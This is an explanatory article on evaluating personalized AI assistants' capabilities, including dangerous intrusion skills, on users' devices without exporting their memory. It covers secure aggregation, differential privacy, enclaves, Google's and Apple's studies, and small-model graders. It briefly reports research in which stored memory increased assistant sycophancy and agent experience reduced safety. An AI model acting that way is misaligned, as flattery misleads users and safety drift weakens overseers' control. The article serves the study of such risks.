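# Federated and On-Device Evaluation of Personalized AI Models Without Exporting User Memory

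## What is tested, where it is stored and who sees the result

Federated evaluation tests many adapted copies of an AI model without collecting the data that makes them different. The organization running the test sends it to every copy, each copy runs it where its data is already stored, and the organization receives only pooled results, such as a total or a histogram. The method grew out of federated learning, in which phones jointly train a shared model by uploading small updates, while the text messages used for training stay on the phone. Applying it to AI assistants with long memories is newer.

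Suppose a developer tests an assistant before release for skill at breaking into computer networks, finds the score acceptable and ships it. After a network engineer has used the assistant every day for a year, her copy has notes on a dozen clients' systems, a folder of scripts that worked, and about forty procedures that the assistant wrote up after finishing a job, including one for getting past a particular kind of firewall. The underlying model hasn't changed, so it will get the same score if the developer runs the release test again, but nobody knows what her copy would score. The usual way to find out is to copy her notes and procedures into a laboratory and test there, but they contain her clients' secrets, and under the newest storage designs the developer could not decrypt them.

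Her notes, scripts and procedures are the *adapted state*, and the released model together with that state is an *instance*. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of assistants with persistent state, explains why a release test is not enough for an instance. If an agent forgets everything after each task, its designer only has to check that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. Those checks are no longer enough once stored state can influence or authorize the next action. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) cites work in which even experience from benign tasks made agents less safe. A federated evaluation could measure how often that happens to ordinary users' instances.

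It would be easier to test in the laboratory on invented users with made-up histories. Personalization benchmarks often do this, using a language model to write the histories. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) warns that such data may miss real human diversity and make the users too alike. An invented network engineer's notes would probably be plausible, but they would be less likely to include the one firewall procedure that matters.

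### Kinds of adapted state

Most of what companies call memory is text. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that chatting with an assistant almost never changes the model's parameters. The application saves notes, looks up the relevant ones when a new message arrives, and gives them to the model along with the message. A user who asks for dinner recommendations gets gluten-free ones because the application found an old note about an allergy. Mistakes can persist as saved notes too. If the user later asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, the system may conclude that the allergy is gone and save that.

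Retrieved documents work like notes, except that the text comes from a reference library, such as a company's manuals. Preferences are notes about how the user likes things done. Adapters are small sets of extra weights trained on one customer's data. They load alongside the released model and, unlike notes, change its computation. An agent can also have procedures and tools. Chen and colleagues describe the whole agent at step *t* as model parameters (Θ), memory and context (M), tools and skills (T), and the workflow rules that route work between them (W). A release test covers the agent at step zero, but the engineer is using it several thousand steps later, after changes mostly to M and T.

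Ding and colleagues also include things that are not usually called memories, such as cached credentials and standing permissions. These matter to a tester because an instance with a working login can do things that the same model cannot do without one.

Stored state has no effect until something activates it, so a note doesn't change the answer if the application never looks it up. A test that sends questions straight to the model bypasses this lookup and measures the released model again, even if it runs on the engineer's own laptop. The test therefore has to go through the whole application, with its retrieval and tools switched on.

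### Three places where the state sits

Some user memory is stored on the user's device. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced Android's newest system for this, AISeal, on October 7, 2026. AISeal is a protected virtual machine, in effect a separate computer inside the phone, with its own encrypted database of personal context. Google designed it to keep the data isolated even if an attacker takes over the phone's operating system. Assistants inside AISeal can query the database, and outbound controls let only the final, intended answer leave. Running a language model inside AISeal depends on future integrations with AICore, Android's service for on-device models, so the part that a capability test needs most was not yet available at the announcement. An evaluation would also need its own permission to send out a test score, because the score is not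 an answer that the user asked for.

Other state is stored in the environment of a tenant, an organization whose data a shared service keeps separate from other customers' data. A bank, for example, might have an assistant that thousands of employees use, with an adapter trained on the bank's own files and a library of internal documents. The Canadian company Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can now access customers' data in its single-tenant model service (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Cohere plans to publish the serving software so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log or export anything.

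The third place is encrypted memory on the operator's own servers. Private AI Compute is Google's service for running its Gemini models on sensitive data in the cloud. At launch, according to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the service discarded a user's data at the end of each session, so there was no adapted state on the server to test. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), dated September 23, presents a persistent memory layer. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes this layer as planned. Google offers its scenarios, such as resuming a conversation on another device, as examples of what the design could do, not as live features.

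In the planned design, each user gets an encrypted database, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs data from it, the device opens an encrypted channel to a sealed part of the server. That part decrypts the data in isolated memory, handles the request, saves any new context and encrypts everything again. Although Google's data center holds the memory and has more than enough computing power to test it, Google could not run a test overnight on a million dormant accounts, because each test would need a user's device to unlock the data.

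Apple, by contrast, keeps stateless computation as a core requirement of its comparable service, even as it extends that service to Google's data centers (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, June 2026). An assessor testing an Apple user's accumulated context would have to look for it outside that service.

### A federated evaluation in five steps

A capability test is a fixed set of tasks, such as twenty network-intrusion exercises, with a scoring rule. The same outline applies to all three locations.

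1. *Send the test.* The operator, the company that runs the assistant, packages the exercises, the scoring rule and the software to run them, and delivers the package to a sample of instances. Anyone who can inspect the package can read the exercises, which is a cost when the exercises are themselves sensitive.
2. *Run it against the instance.* The software gives the exercises to the assistant with its memory, procedures and tools in place. It should work on a temporary copy and discard whatever the assistant writes. These agents save experience, and an instance that remembered the test would be a different instance afterwards.
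3. *Score it.* A program on the spot compares each result with the rule. This is easy if the exercise is to recover a hidden password and much harder if the answer is an essay, which needs a second model to grade it. The engineer's instance solves 17 of 20.
4. *Protect the score.* The software reduces the result to a fixed, small form. With four buckets (0–4, 5–9, 10–14 and 15–20 exercises solved) the engineer's report is 0, 0, 0, 1. It then masks, encrypts or adds noise to those numbers.
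5. *Combine and release.* A server adds the reports from all instances and publishes the four totals, provided that enough instances took part.

Companies have run this kind of infrastructure for years. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) describes it for a model that selects apps on a phone. The server sends a task, a plug-in on the device runs it on local records, and the device returns metrics and encrypted results. These metrics, however, score the model on the user's own data. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019) also tests a personalized model this way, using a held-back part of the data stored on the device. Each device therefore runs a different test, and the pooled result shows whether personalization helps people with the things they already do. The intrusion exercises, by contrast, are the same on every device. Only the adapted state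 varies, and the result shows what each instance can do, including things its user has never asked for.

The difference also changes the reason for pooling results. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (2021), which describes Apple's system, explains that one device often has so little data that its result is mostly uncertain, and only totals over many devices are informative. A fixed test of reasonable length avoids this problem, since a score of 17 out of 20 on one instance is informative by itself. Pooling fixed-test scores therefore does little for the statistics, but it does protect the engineer's privacy. These scores are still personal, because if passing exercise 14 requires knowing one client's firewall, a pass reveals that the engineer's notes cover that client. Pooling also discards the individual scores, which an assessor would like to have.

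### Adding up scores that nobody can read

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets a server learn the sum of many reports but nothing else about any individual report. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that uses random masks, which cancel when the reports are added. In an example with two devices, device A stores a count of 7 solved exercises and device B a count of 12, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 99 + 1 = 0.

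Suppose device A has a score of 7, device B has a score of 12, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. A picks a random number, 61, B picks 23, and they exchange these numbers over a private channel. A's mask is 61 − 23 = 38, and B's is 23 − 61 = −38, which wraps around to 62. A sends the server 7 + 38 = 45, and B sends 12 + 62 = 74. Either number alone is consistent with any score. The server adds them to get 119, which wraps around to 19, the true total. With only two devices the protection is weak, because anyone who knows the total and A's score can subtract to find B's. With thousands, each device exchanges random numbers with many others, and an outsider can't work out one device's score by subtraction unless nearly all the others collude.

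But phones can lose their connection, and if B drops out before sending its report, A's mask never cancels. In Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol, each device splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the other devices. If enough devices remain, they can help the server remove the uncancelled mask. A dishonest server could then pretend that B had dropped out, collect the shares, and unmask a report that B had in fact sent. To prevent this, every device adds a second, private mask, and the remaining devices reveal shares for only one of the two kinds of mask for any given device. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the devices.

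The protocol's communication overhead is large relative to a short test report. Bonawitz and colleagues designed it for model updates with a million entries, for which it sends only 1.73 times as much data as an unprotected upload with 1,024 devices. A test report has perhaps four entries, but by their communication formula, keys and shares alone still come to about 230 kilobytes per device in a group of that size. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later variant, SecAgg+, in which each device exchanges secrets with a limited set of neighbors, so the server's total communication grows roughly in line with the number of devices rather than with its square.

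The protocol has two gaps. It assumes that devices report honestly, and the masks make false reports indistinguishable from true ones. It also doesn't prevent the total from revealing a person's result. If the operator runs the test on Monday with the engineer and on Tuesday without her, and the count in the top bucket falls from one to zero, the operator can infer that her result was in that bucket.

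### Noise and what epsilon means

Differential privacy deals with the Monday-and-Tuesday problem. It is a property of the whole procedure *M* that turns reports into a published result. Let *D* be a set of reports that includes the engineer's and *D′* the same set without hers. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

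Epsilon (ε) limits how much her presence can change the odds of anything the operator might publish. Delta (δ) is a small allowance, often far below one in a million, for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose a published result would have a 10% chance without her. Ignoring delta, her participation can raise that chance to about 11% with ε = 0.1, or about 27% with ε = 1. With ε = 10, the formula permits a factor of 22,000, which is effectively no limit. Any procedure that uses the data needs randomness to meet the definition, so the published totals are deliberately made slightly inaccurate.

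The guarantee covers a *privacy unit*, which may be one upload, one user or one tenant, so any epsilon has to be read together with its unit. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (Lin, Wang and Zhang, 2026) follows a single fact, a medical restriction, as an assistant copies it into summaries and procedures. If the guarantee protects one record and the fact has reached *k* records, the generic bound for the fact is *k* times epsilon. At ε = 1 per record, a fact in five records raises the factor e^ε from 2.7 to 148. Repeated testing has a similar effect. Under the simplest accounting, an instance that uploads a score every month at ε = 1 reaches a total ε of 12 by the end of the year.

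Under *local* differential privacy, each device adds noise to its answer before sending it. In an old method for yes-or-no questions, a device asked whether the instance solved exercise 14 flips a coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it flips again and reports that flip. Every yes is then deniable (ε is about 1.1), and the engineer need not trust the server. The total is less accurate, though, because the coins alone produce around 250 yeses among a thousand instances, and that number varies by a dozen or so from run to run. Under *central* differential privacy, a trusted party computes the exact total and adds noise once, typically one or two counts for a similar ε. This is far more accurate, but the engineer has to trust whoever sees the exact total.

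### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an attempt to make that trusted party a machine. Google uses AMD's SEV-SNP technology, which divides a server's memory into encrypted segments that only the virtual machine using them can read, so the underlying operating system and the company that owns the server see only ciphertext (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Devices could send their scores to such an enclave, which would build the histogram, add central noise and release four numbers. Google already offers this arrangement, called confidential federated analytics, for usage statistics from Private AI Compute.

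Remote attestation gives a device reason to believe that the enclave is running the expected program. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key installed at the factory. The device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with one it already trusts, and sends data only if they match. This check is only as reliable as the list of trusted fingerprints. In its 2025 release, Google checked its servers against its own internal reference values and published fingerprints of its server programs in a public ledger. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence later. The 2026 memory design includes a tamper-proof public record of the server software and an independent audit.

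Doubts about the hardware remain. According to Lin and colleagues, an enclave's protection depends on intact hardware, working attestation, and an honest account of what memory access patterns leak. Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attackers with privileged access, and for components that could leak user data it roots attestation in chips from at least two independent vendors. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that enclaves do not resolve the conflict between AI and encrypted messaging. Even with better chips, attesting an evaluation would prove only which program ran. The signature would still be valid if the program contained a poor test, or if the operator ran it only on instances it expected to do well.

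### Who wants to know what

The engineer, as the *user*, wants her notes to stay unread and her score to stay unattributed, since an operator that knew her score was 17 out of 20 might suspend her account. She would also like to see what leaves her phone. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone's secure sandbox* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that a beta version of Android lets users log and review data leaving Private Compute Core, the existing sandbox for features such as Smart Reply. The logs cover at most three days, or 12 hours in the detailed setting. Such a log could show her that a report was sent, but she would learn little from reading the report if it was masked. Where the instance belongs to a tenant, the employer has similar wishes and may also want to hide from the operator what its staff use the assistant for.

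The *operator* wants to know whether its product has become more useful or more dangerous in the field, but it has reasons not to hold users' raw memories. Loomba and Leong note that saved memories usually sit in searchable storage and may carry the legal duties of any database of personal information, including access, correction and deletion, and copying many users' instances into a laboratory would multiply those duties. The operator also wants to keep the model's weights secret, and may want to hide a bad result.

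The *assessor* is whoever must judge risk from the report, either a safety team inside the company or an outside auditor or regulator. Assessors want to know the distribution of scores, especially its upper end, how many instances declined or failed to respond, and whether those instances differ from the ones that answered. An outside assessor may want to keep the exercises from the operator, which could otherwise train the model to do well on them. Outside assessors also have to worry that the operator runs the server that adds up the results, as it does in most existing systems.

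The assessor and the engineer want opposite things if her instance is the only one in ten thousand that can do something serious, because that is the instance the assessor most needs to find. A histogram with a single entry in the top bucket would show that such an instance exists without giving anyone a way to reach it. After the procedure adds noise to protect her, that entry might not correspond to any instance.

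## Google's 2019 test of personalized keyboard models

In *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (2019), Kangkang Wang and colleagues at Google tested whether a phone keyboard's next-word suggestions would improve if each phone trained its own copy of the model on what its owner typed. They expected most people to benefit but some copies to get worse, for example by overfitting, which means learning a small sample so closely that the model does poorly on new text. They couldn't check this on Google's servers because the text was on the phones. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used privacy-preserving techniques to evaluate personalization on a large population of live users.

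The model was a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. It was tiny by today's standards, with one layer of 670 units, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 1.4 million parameters. Google had trained the shared version by federated learning on phones set to US English. Training took four or five days, during which 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences.

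### Two scores from each phone

A phone could take part when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server sent it the shared model and training instructions. The phone split its stored typing by date, using the oldest 80% for training and the newest 20% for testing. Splitting by date makes the test resemble real use, where a model trained on older messages predicts new ones.

The phone first scored the shared model on the test portion. It then fine-tuned the model by training it further on the older text, stopping after 5,000 tokens (roughly, words) or one pass through the data, whichever came first. It scored the fine-tuned model on the same test portion and uploaded the change in the metrics. For example, if the shared model predicted 166 of 1,000 words correctly and the personalized one predicted 190, the change in accuracy was +0.024. The server collected these changes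 into histograms. Nobody had to label the data, because the correct answer was the word the owner typed next. Apple did not have such ready-made answers when it later evaluated personalized speech recognition.

Wang and colleagues tried nine training settings. They varied the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each update. The mean changes in accuracy, from a baseline of 0.166, were:

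| Batch size | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 | Learning rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.012 | +0.024 | −0.019 |
| 10 | +0.008 | +0.022 | +0.002 |
| 20 | +0.005 | +0.018 | +0.015 |

The best setting raised mean accuracy to 0.19, a relative gain of 14.5%, or about one more word predicted correctly in every 42. With the same batch size and a learning rate ten times higher, personalization lowered mean accuracy, probably because large updates based on few examples overshot. A company that tested only the shared model and then turned on personalization with that setting would have made its keyboard less accurate without knowing it.

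At the best setting, 47% of users gained at least 0.02. The histograms were more informative at batch size 20, where the lower learning rate had the better mean (0.018 against 0.015) but the higher one gave more users a gain of at least 0.02 (39% against 29%). The higher rate spread people out in both directions, with more big winners and more big losers, and Wang and colleagues concluded that neither setting was clearly superior. (The labels on these two histograms give the batch size as 10, but the means match 20.)

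Wang and colleagues give the number of phones as over 500,000 beside their table of results and over 300,000 in their text, without explaining the difference. They drew the histograms from only tens of thousands of phones. Any of these samples is large enough to estimate a mean, but an assessor would still want to know whether 200,000 phones had started the test and failed to report, since those phones could differ from the rest.

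### Who gained

Wang and colleagues also sorted phones into four groups by how much text they held, this time allowing up to 10,000 training tokens. Phones with more text gained more from personalization, although at a learning rate of 0.1 the gain leveled off between the top two groups. Phones with very little text did best with a learning rate of 1.0, so using the same rate for all phones was not ideal.

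Wang and colleagues also grouped phones by the shared model's accuracy and found the largest gains where it was lowest. They reported gains of more than 0.25 for phones with a baseline accuracy of 0.1 or less, and under 0.2 for phones at 0.2 or more. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a mean gain of 0.024, so they may be relative gains or misplaced decimal points. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, because the shared model can score badly by luck on a short test, and a personalized model that makes different guesses won't make all the same errors. Still, the direction is plausible, because someone who writes unlike the average user has the most to gain from a personalized model. This is also a reason for safety testers to look beyond typical users, since adaptation may change the model most for unusual ones.

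### The keyboard since 2019

Google kept using the small network for years. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, still used one layer of 670 units, although larger vocabularies and separate tables for input and output words raised its size to between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. By then Google trained all of the keyboard's neural next-word models with differential privacy. Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, report that Google has a newer small architecture called SI-CIFG, and that small models still predict the next word while large language models do jobs such as proofreading. Google has since moved some of the training off the phone and into enclaves, and Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that models trained there have reached 10 million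 parameters.

All of these are shared models. On the Pixel 11, released in August 2026, the keyboard's newer personalization uses Private AI Compute to draft messages in the owner's style from typing history and a snapshot of the screen, according to 9to5Google's *Pixel 11 Gboard Writing tools offer ‘Personalized suggestions’ with Gemini Intelligence*. The phone apparently gives the model this material as context instead of training a private copy of the weights. There is no equivalent of the 2019 fine-tuning step, but a tester can still make the comparison by running the same model once with the history and once without it.

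### The same comparison for capabilities

For the network engineer's assistant, that would mean running the twenty intrusion exercises twice on her laptop, once with her notes, scripts and procedures and once without them. The model version, hardware, tools and time limit would stay the same, so any difference in results beyond chance would come from those materials.

In the keyboard test, every phone needed its own baseline because some people's typing is much easier to predict than others'. With fixed exercises, running both the released and personalized versions on each device is still useful, though it doubles the computing. The released model should score about the same everywhere, so an operator could skip its run on the device and subtract its laboratory score instead. But that subtraction would also count the effects of a newer version of the app, or of a slow laptop that runs out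 of time, as effects of memory.

A test of this kind can compare several personalization strategies with the shared model. TensorFlow has a ready-made function for this, *tff.learning.algorithms.build_personalization_eval_computation*, in which each device returns one set of metrics for the shared model and one for each strategy. A capability tester could use the same layout to run the assistant with notes only and with procedures only, and find out which of them changed the results.

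Pairing also makes small changes easier to detect. If *A* and *B* are the two versions' scores on an exercise, the variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The last term is large when both versions tend to solve and fail the same exercises. Suppose the released model solves nine of twenty exercises, and a user's instance solves the same nine plus two more. The standard error of that two-exercise gain would be about 3.1 exercises if the two versions had taken unrelated sets of exercises, but pairing the results reduces it to about 1.3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends pairing wherever practical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same recommendation.

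The histogram matters even more to a safety assessor than it did to the keyboard team. A product manager can reasonably choose the setting with the best mean, but an assessor worried about a few instances with large gains would look first at the setting with the heavier right tail, even if its mean is lower. A later section calculates how thoroughly an average can hide a small group.

Chance also puts some devices in the tails of the distribution. A phone with 1,000 words of stored typing has a 200-word test, on which a gain of 0.02 is four words, so some of the 47% probably reached that gain by luck, and some people with real gains must have fallen short of it. An AI agent adds more randomness because it may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail on the next. If 10,000 devices each ran a released model twice without memory, and the model had an even chance of solving each of twenty exercises,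 about 770 would record a gain of five or more exercises, and about 11 a gain of ten or more. Someone reading a histogram could easily mistake those 11 for dangerous instances.

To measure the noise, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples of the same model, so any difference must be chance. In a federated evaluation, some devices could run the released model twice and report the difference between the two runs instead. If the null histogram has 11 devices per 10,000 at a gain of ten or more and the real one has 60, adaptation probably explains about 50 of the 60, although nobody can tell which ones. Kaplan's method, which the 2026 paper adapts, also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known real effect. Here, the controls might be a few test devices with a working firewall procedure planted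 in their memory. If their scores don't rise, the test isn't reaching the memory at all.

The gain in score alone is not enough to judge danger. An instance that goes from 2 exercises to 8 has gained more than one that goes from 14 to 17, but the second is more worrying. The report should therefore give the final score with the gain, for instance as a grid of four score ranges by four gain ranges. Each of the sixteen cells then contains fewer instances, so any privacy noise hides more of what is in it.

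### A gate on the device

Wang and colleagues also proposed a gate, a rule on the phone that accepts or rejects the personalized model before the owner uses it. The phone would switch to its own copy if that improved the owner's experience and otherwise keep the shared model. The evaluation would help choose the gate's threshold and the training settings. They did not report a threshold or any results from a working gate.

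A safety version would reverse the rule, rejecting an adaptation that raised the score on the intrusion exercises above a limit. It could act on the one instance in ten thousand that most needs attention without revealing whose it is. But in the even-chance example, a rule that blocked any gain of five exercises would also block nearly 8% of instances that had not changed. Repeated runs would reduce these errors but drain more battery. Gating was also easier for the keyboard because a fine-tuned copy is a single object to accept or reject, while an assistant adds to its memory after every job. An owner who wanted the stronger instance might also be able to switch the gate off.

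Either gate protects only against problems that its metric measures. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that user memory profiles were associated with more agreement sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout. That increase could pass as an improvement if the gate scored an assistant on how well it predicted or pleased its owner.

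### Limits of the keyboard test

In the 2019 test, each phone sent a report to the server, which built the histograms. Wang and colleagues mention that federated learning can be combined with secure aggregation and differential privacy, but they do not describe masking the metric reports or adding noise to them. These reports expose little about a keyboard user, since an accuracy of 0.12 suggests only that the person's typing is hard to predict. A report that the model on an identifiable laptop solved 17 of 20 intrusion exercises is more sensitive, so a capability test can't use the same reporting design.

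The personalized models were also made for the experiment. Each phone trained its own copy during the test, and that copy never supplied the suggestions the owner saw. The results show what personalization would do if Google switched it on, so the procedure is well suited to checking a new memory feature before launch. The engineer's instance, however, developed over a year of work that no overnight training run could recreate, so a tester has to test it as it is.

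Even for a keyboard, accuracy on stored text is a proxy for usefulness. When Daly and colleagues tested a new shared model on live users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm, they measured typing speed and how often people modified the keyboard's suggestions. Accuracy on stored text is a much worse proxy for dangerous capability, because the histogram would not change if a model got better at something harmful that the user never typed about.

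## Apple's evaluation of personalized speech recognition and news ranking

Google's keyboard test could compare each prediction with the word the user actually typed. A phone that transcribes speech has only the recording and its own guess at the words. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, by Matthias Paulik and colleagues at Apple, explains how they scored these guesses without knowing what people had said. Evaluating an AI assistant's written answers poses the same problem when the answers can't leave the user's device.

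Apple's recognizer had a general vocabulary of several hundred thousand words. Each phone added small grammars built from its owner's contacts, search history, frequently visited places and typing. About 30 global settings controlled how phones built and used these grammars, such as how much weight to give a contact the owner often calls. Apple wanted settings that worked well on everyone's private data, which it could not see.

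### How a test reaches a phone

Apple publishes each test as a *task descriptor*, a file that lists the conditions for taking part. Periodically, phones that are free to run tests download the available descriptors and check the conditions locally. A task might require a certain operating system version, or only recordings of dictation rather than assistant requests. The phone picks one of the matching tasks at random, with odds that Apple sets in the descriptor. It then downloads the full test, including any models, and passes it to a plug-in written for the feature being tested.

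A plug-in can run any computation. One rebuilds speech grammars and another re-ranks news articles, and the core system handles both the same way. In principle a plug-in could also run the twenty intrusion exercises, although an agent that works for an hour on each would use far more of a laptop's resources than processing a few recordings does.

The phone keeps test data in an encrypted store. An app can save a random sample of interactions there, limit the number of records and delete them after a set number of days. If the owner leaves the program, the phone erases the store. These limits are sensible for recordings, but a capability test that needs an assistant's memory would have to use the live memory, because the engineer's firewall procedure, for example, might be ten months old and already deleted from such a store.

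Owners can look up in their privacy settings what the phone has sent.

### Estimating errors without a transcript

The standard measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words changed, added or deleted to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. Apple could have treated users' edits as corrections, but then the test data would have consisted mostly of mistakes that people noticed and bothered to fix. Asking users for ratings would have depended on their willingness to respond, and different people rate differently. Paulik and colleagues also discuss having a slower, more accurate model write the reference answers on the device.

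For speech they chose a confidence model, which gives each recognized word a probability of being correct. The estimated word error rate of an utterance *U* is

$$\mathrm{eWER}(U)=100\times\left(1-\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{W\in U}c(W,D)\right)+\rho ,$$

where |*U*| is the number of recognized words and *c*(*W*, *D*) is the confidence in word *W*, given features *D* of the recognition. If a phone hears "call Siobhan at work" with confidences of 0.95, 0.60, 0.98 and 0.97, the average is 0.875 and the estimate is 12.5% plus ρ. The constant ρ makes up for words that the recognizer missed, which have no confidence score because they never reached the transcript.

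Apple's confidence model used features that are largely independent of the personal grammars, such as how well the sounds matched and how long each word lasted. Adding "Siobhan" to a phone's grammar makes the recognizer more likely to output that name. If the confidence model counted this as evidence, personalization would raise the confidence score whether or not anyone had said "Siobhan". This choice of features is the part most worth copying, because a grader for AI agents needs similar independence. If the grader can read engineer's notes that describe a script as reliable, it may pass the script too easily.

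Apple could check the estimate against the true value in one case, a simple form of personalization that used only contact names. It could test this on a small set of recordings on its servers that had human transcripts and matching contact names.

| Test set | Requests | Actual error rate | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 3,654 | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| Federated | 10,000 | unknown | 14.4% |
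| Federated | 100,000 | unknown | 13.2% |
| Federated | 300,000 | unknown | 13.1% |

The federated estimate needed about 100,000 requests to stabilize, largely because the confidence model is noisy. It then stayed a point above the central figure. Paulik and colleagues traced this gap to recordings of only background noise, which were still on people's phones but no longer in Apple's central test set.

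The agreement between 12.0% and 12.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because large errors on individual requests can cancel in an average. Paulik and colleagues also don't say which data they used to set ρ. If they used similar recordings, that would have brought the two averages closer together.

The one-point gap probably did little harm to the tuning, because each phone compared settings on the same recordings, and the noise-only ones should have raised every setting's estimate by a similar amount. An assessor testing whether an instance can do something at all has no such comparison to cancel the offset, so it would directly bias the result. For an agent, the equivalents of noise-only recordings would be empty files, refusals and runs that crashed halfway. A laboratory may well remove these before validating its grader, which would then be untested on such cases when it runs on users'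 machines.

Apple could check the final result better because the speech was going to its servers anyway. Its phones worked together with a recognizer on the server, so the finished transcripts were available there, and human graders could listen to a sample of anonymized requests. In 1,504 requests where the combined system had changed the transcript using a word or phrase from the personal grammar, the error rate was 20.1%, compared with 24.4% for the server's recognizer alone. In 2,347 other requests with changed transcripts, the rates were 14.4% and 14.6%. Only about a tenth of transcripts of requests to the assistant changed, so the gain over all requests was roughly 0.2 percentage points. Still, the settings Apple had chosen with an estimated metric also did better on a real one.

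### Small models as graders

Some intrusion exercises, such as planning how to get from a compromised laptop to a payroll server, would need a second language model as the grader. The plan may name machines that belong to the engineer's clients, so the grader would have to run on her laptop. It would share the laptop with the assistant, so it would have to be small, perhaps 3 to 14 billion parameters.

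Small models grade well when given the correct answer. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on grading answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, always with a reference answer. The best, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, gave the correct verdict 89.55% of the time, and a 3.8-billion-parameter version reached 88.22%. Phi-4 did much worse at rating quality. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with human ratings of summaries, and only 0.21 with the scores that much larger models gave to conversations.

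Laddha and colleagues also found that telling a weak grader, LLaMA-3.1-8B, to be lenient cut its accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6%, though Qwen3-14B's accuracy hardly changed. A saved preference such as "be encouraging about my work" might have a similar effect, so the grader should run without the user's settings or notes.

A consistent grader can still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two local models score 300 answers three times each on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. Qwen2.5-7B did somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.340 and scores that were 9.5 points too high. Averaging more runs of either grader would have corrected almost none of this error. The answers came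 from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, a very weak model, so the errors may differ in size for a modern assistant's answers.

Larger graders generally agree more closely with experts. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared six sizes of Qwen2.5 on ratings of 1,600 summaries. The average correlation with a panel of experts rose from 0.133 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.484 at 7 billion and 0.550 at 32 billion, with a dip at 3 billion. A single expert reached 0.761 against the rest of the panel. The largest model's correlation with a panel of crowdworkers was only 0.04, although the crowdworkers agreed well with one another. An operator that reports its grader's agreement with humans therefore has to say which humans, and for intrusion plans they should be professional testers of network defenses.

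Other results are more encouraging. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that several models of 32 billion parameters or more, and a few smaller ones such as Qwen2.5 14B, agreed strongly with humans on basic quality and security tasks. In *PRBench* (2025), graders only had to mark whether each item on an expert's checklist was present. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini agreed with experts about as closely as two experts agreed with each other, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed less closely. These three models run in the cloud, but an assessor could use the same checklist format with a model on a laptop.

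Many of the small models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably grade better, but borderline answers remain hard even for recent models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 was right on 98% of cases where there was near agreement on the verdict and 62% of ambiguous ones, and that 87% of its errors were too lenient. Results also depend on the choice of grader. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small cloud models preferred the same answer on only 22 of 29 questions.

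Apple's method used a second model trained to estimate confidence. Using the assistant's own confidence would take less compute, but *RPRA* (2026) found that small language models are typically over- or underconfident when they predict how a grader will score them.

An assessor can correct for a grader's errors on average if their size is known, much as ρ corrected for missed words. Suppose the grader passes a fraction *s* of the answers that deserve a pass and a fraction *f* of those that don't. With a true pass rate *p*, the recorded rate is *q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and therefore

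$$p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

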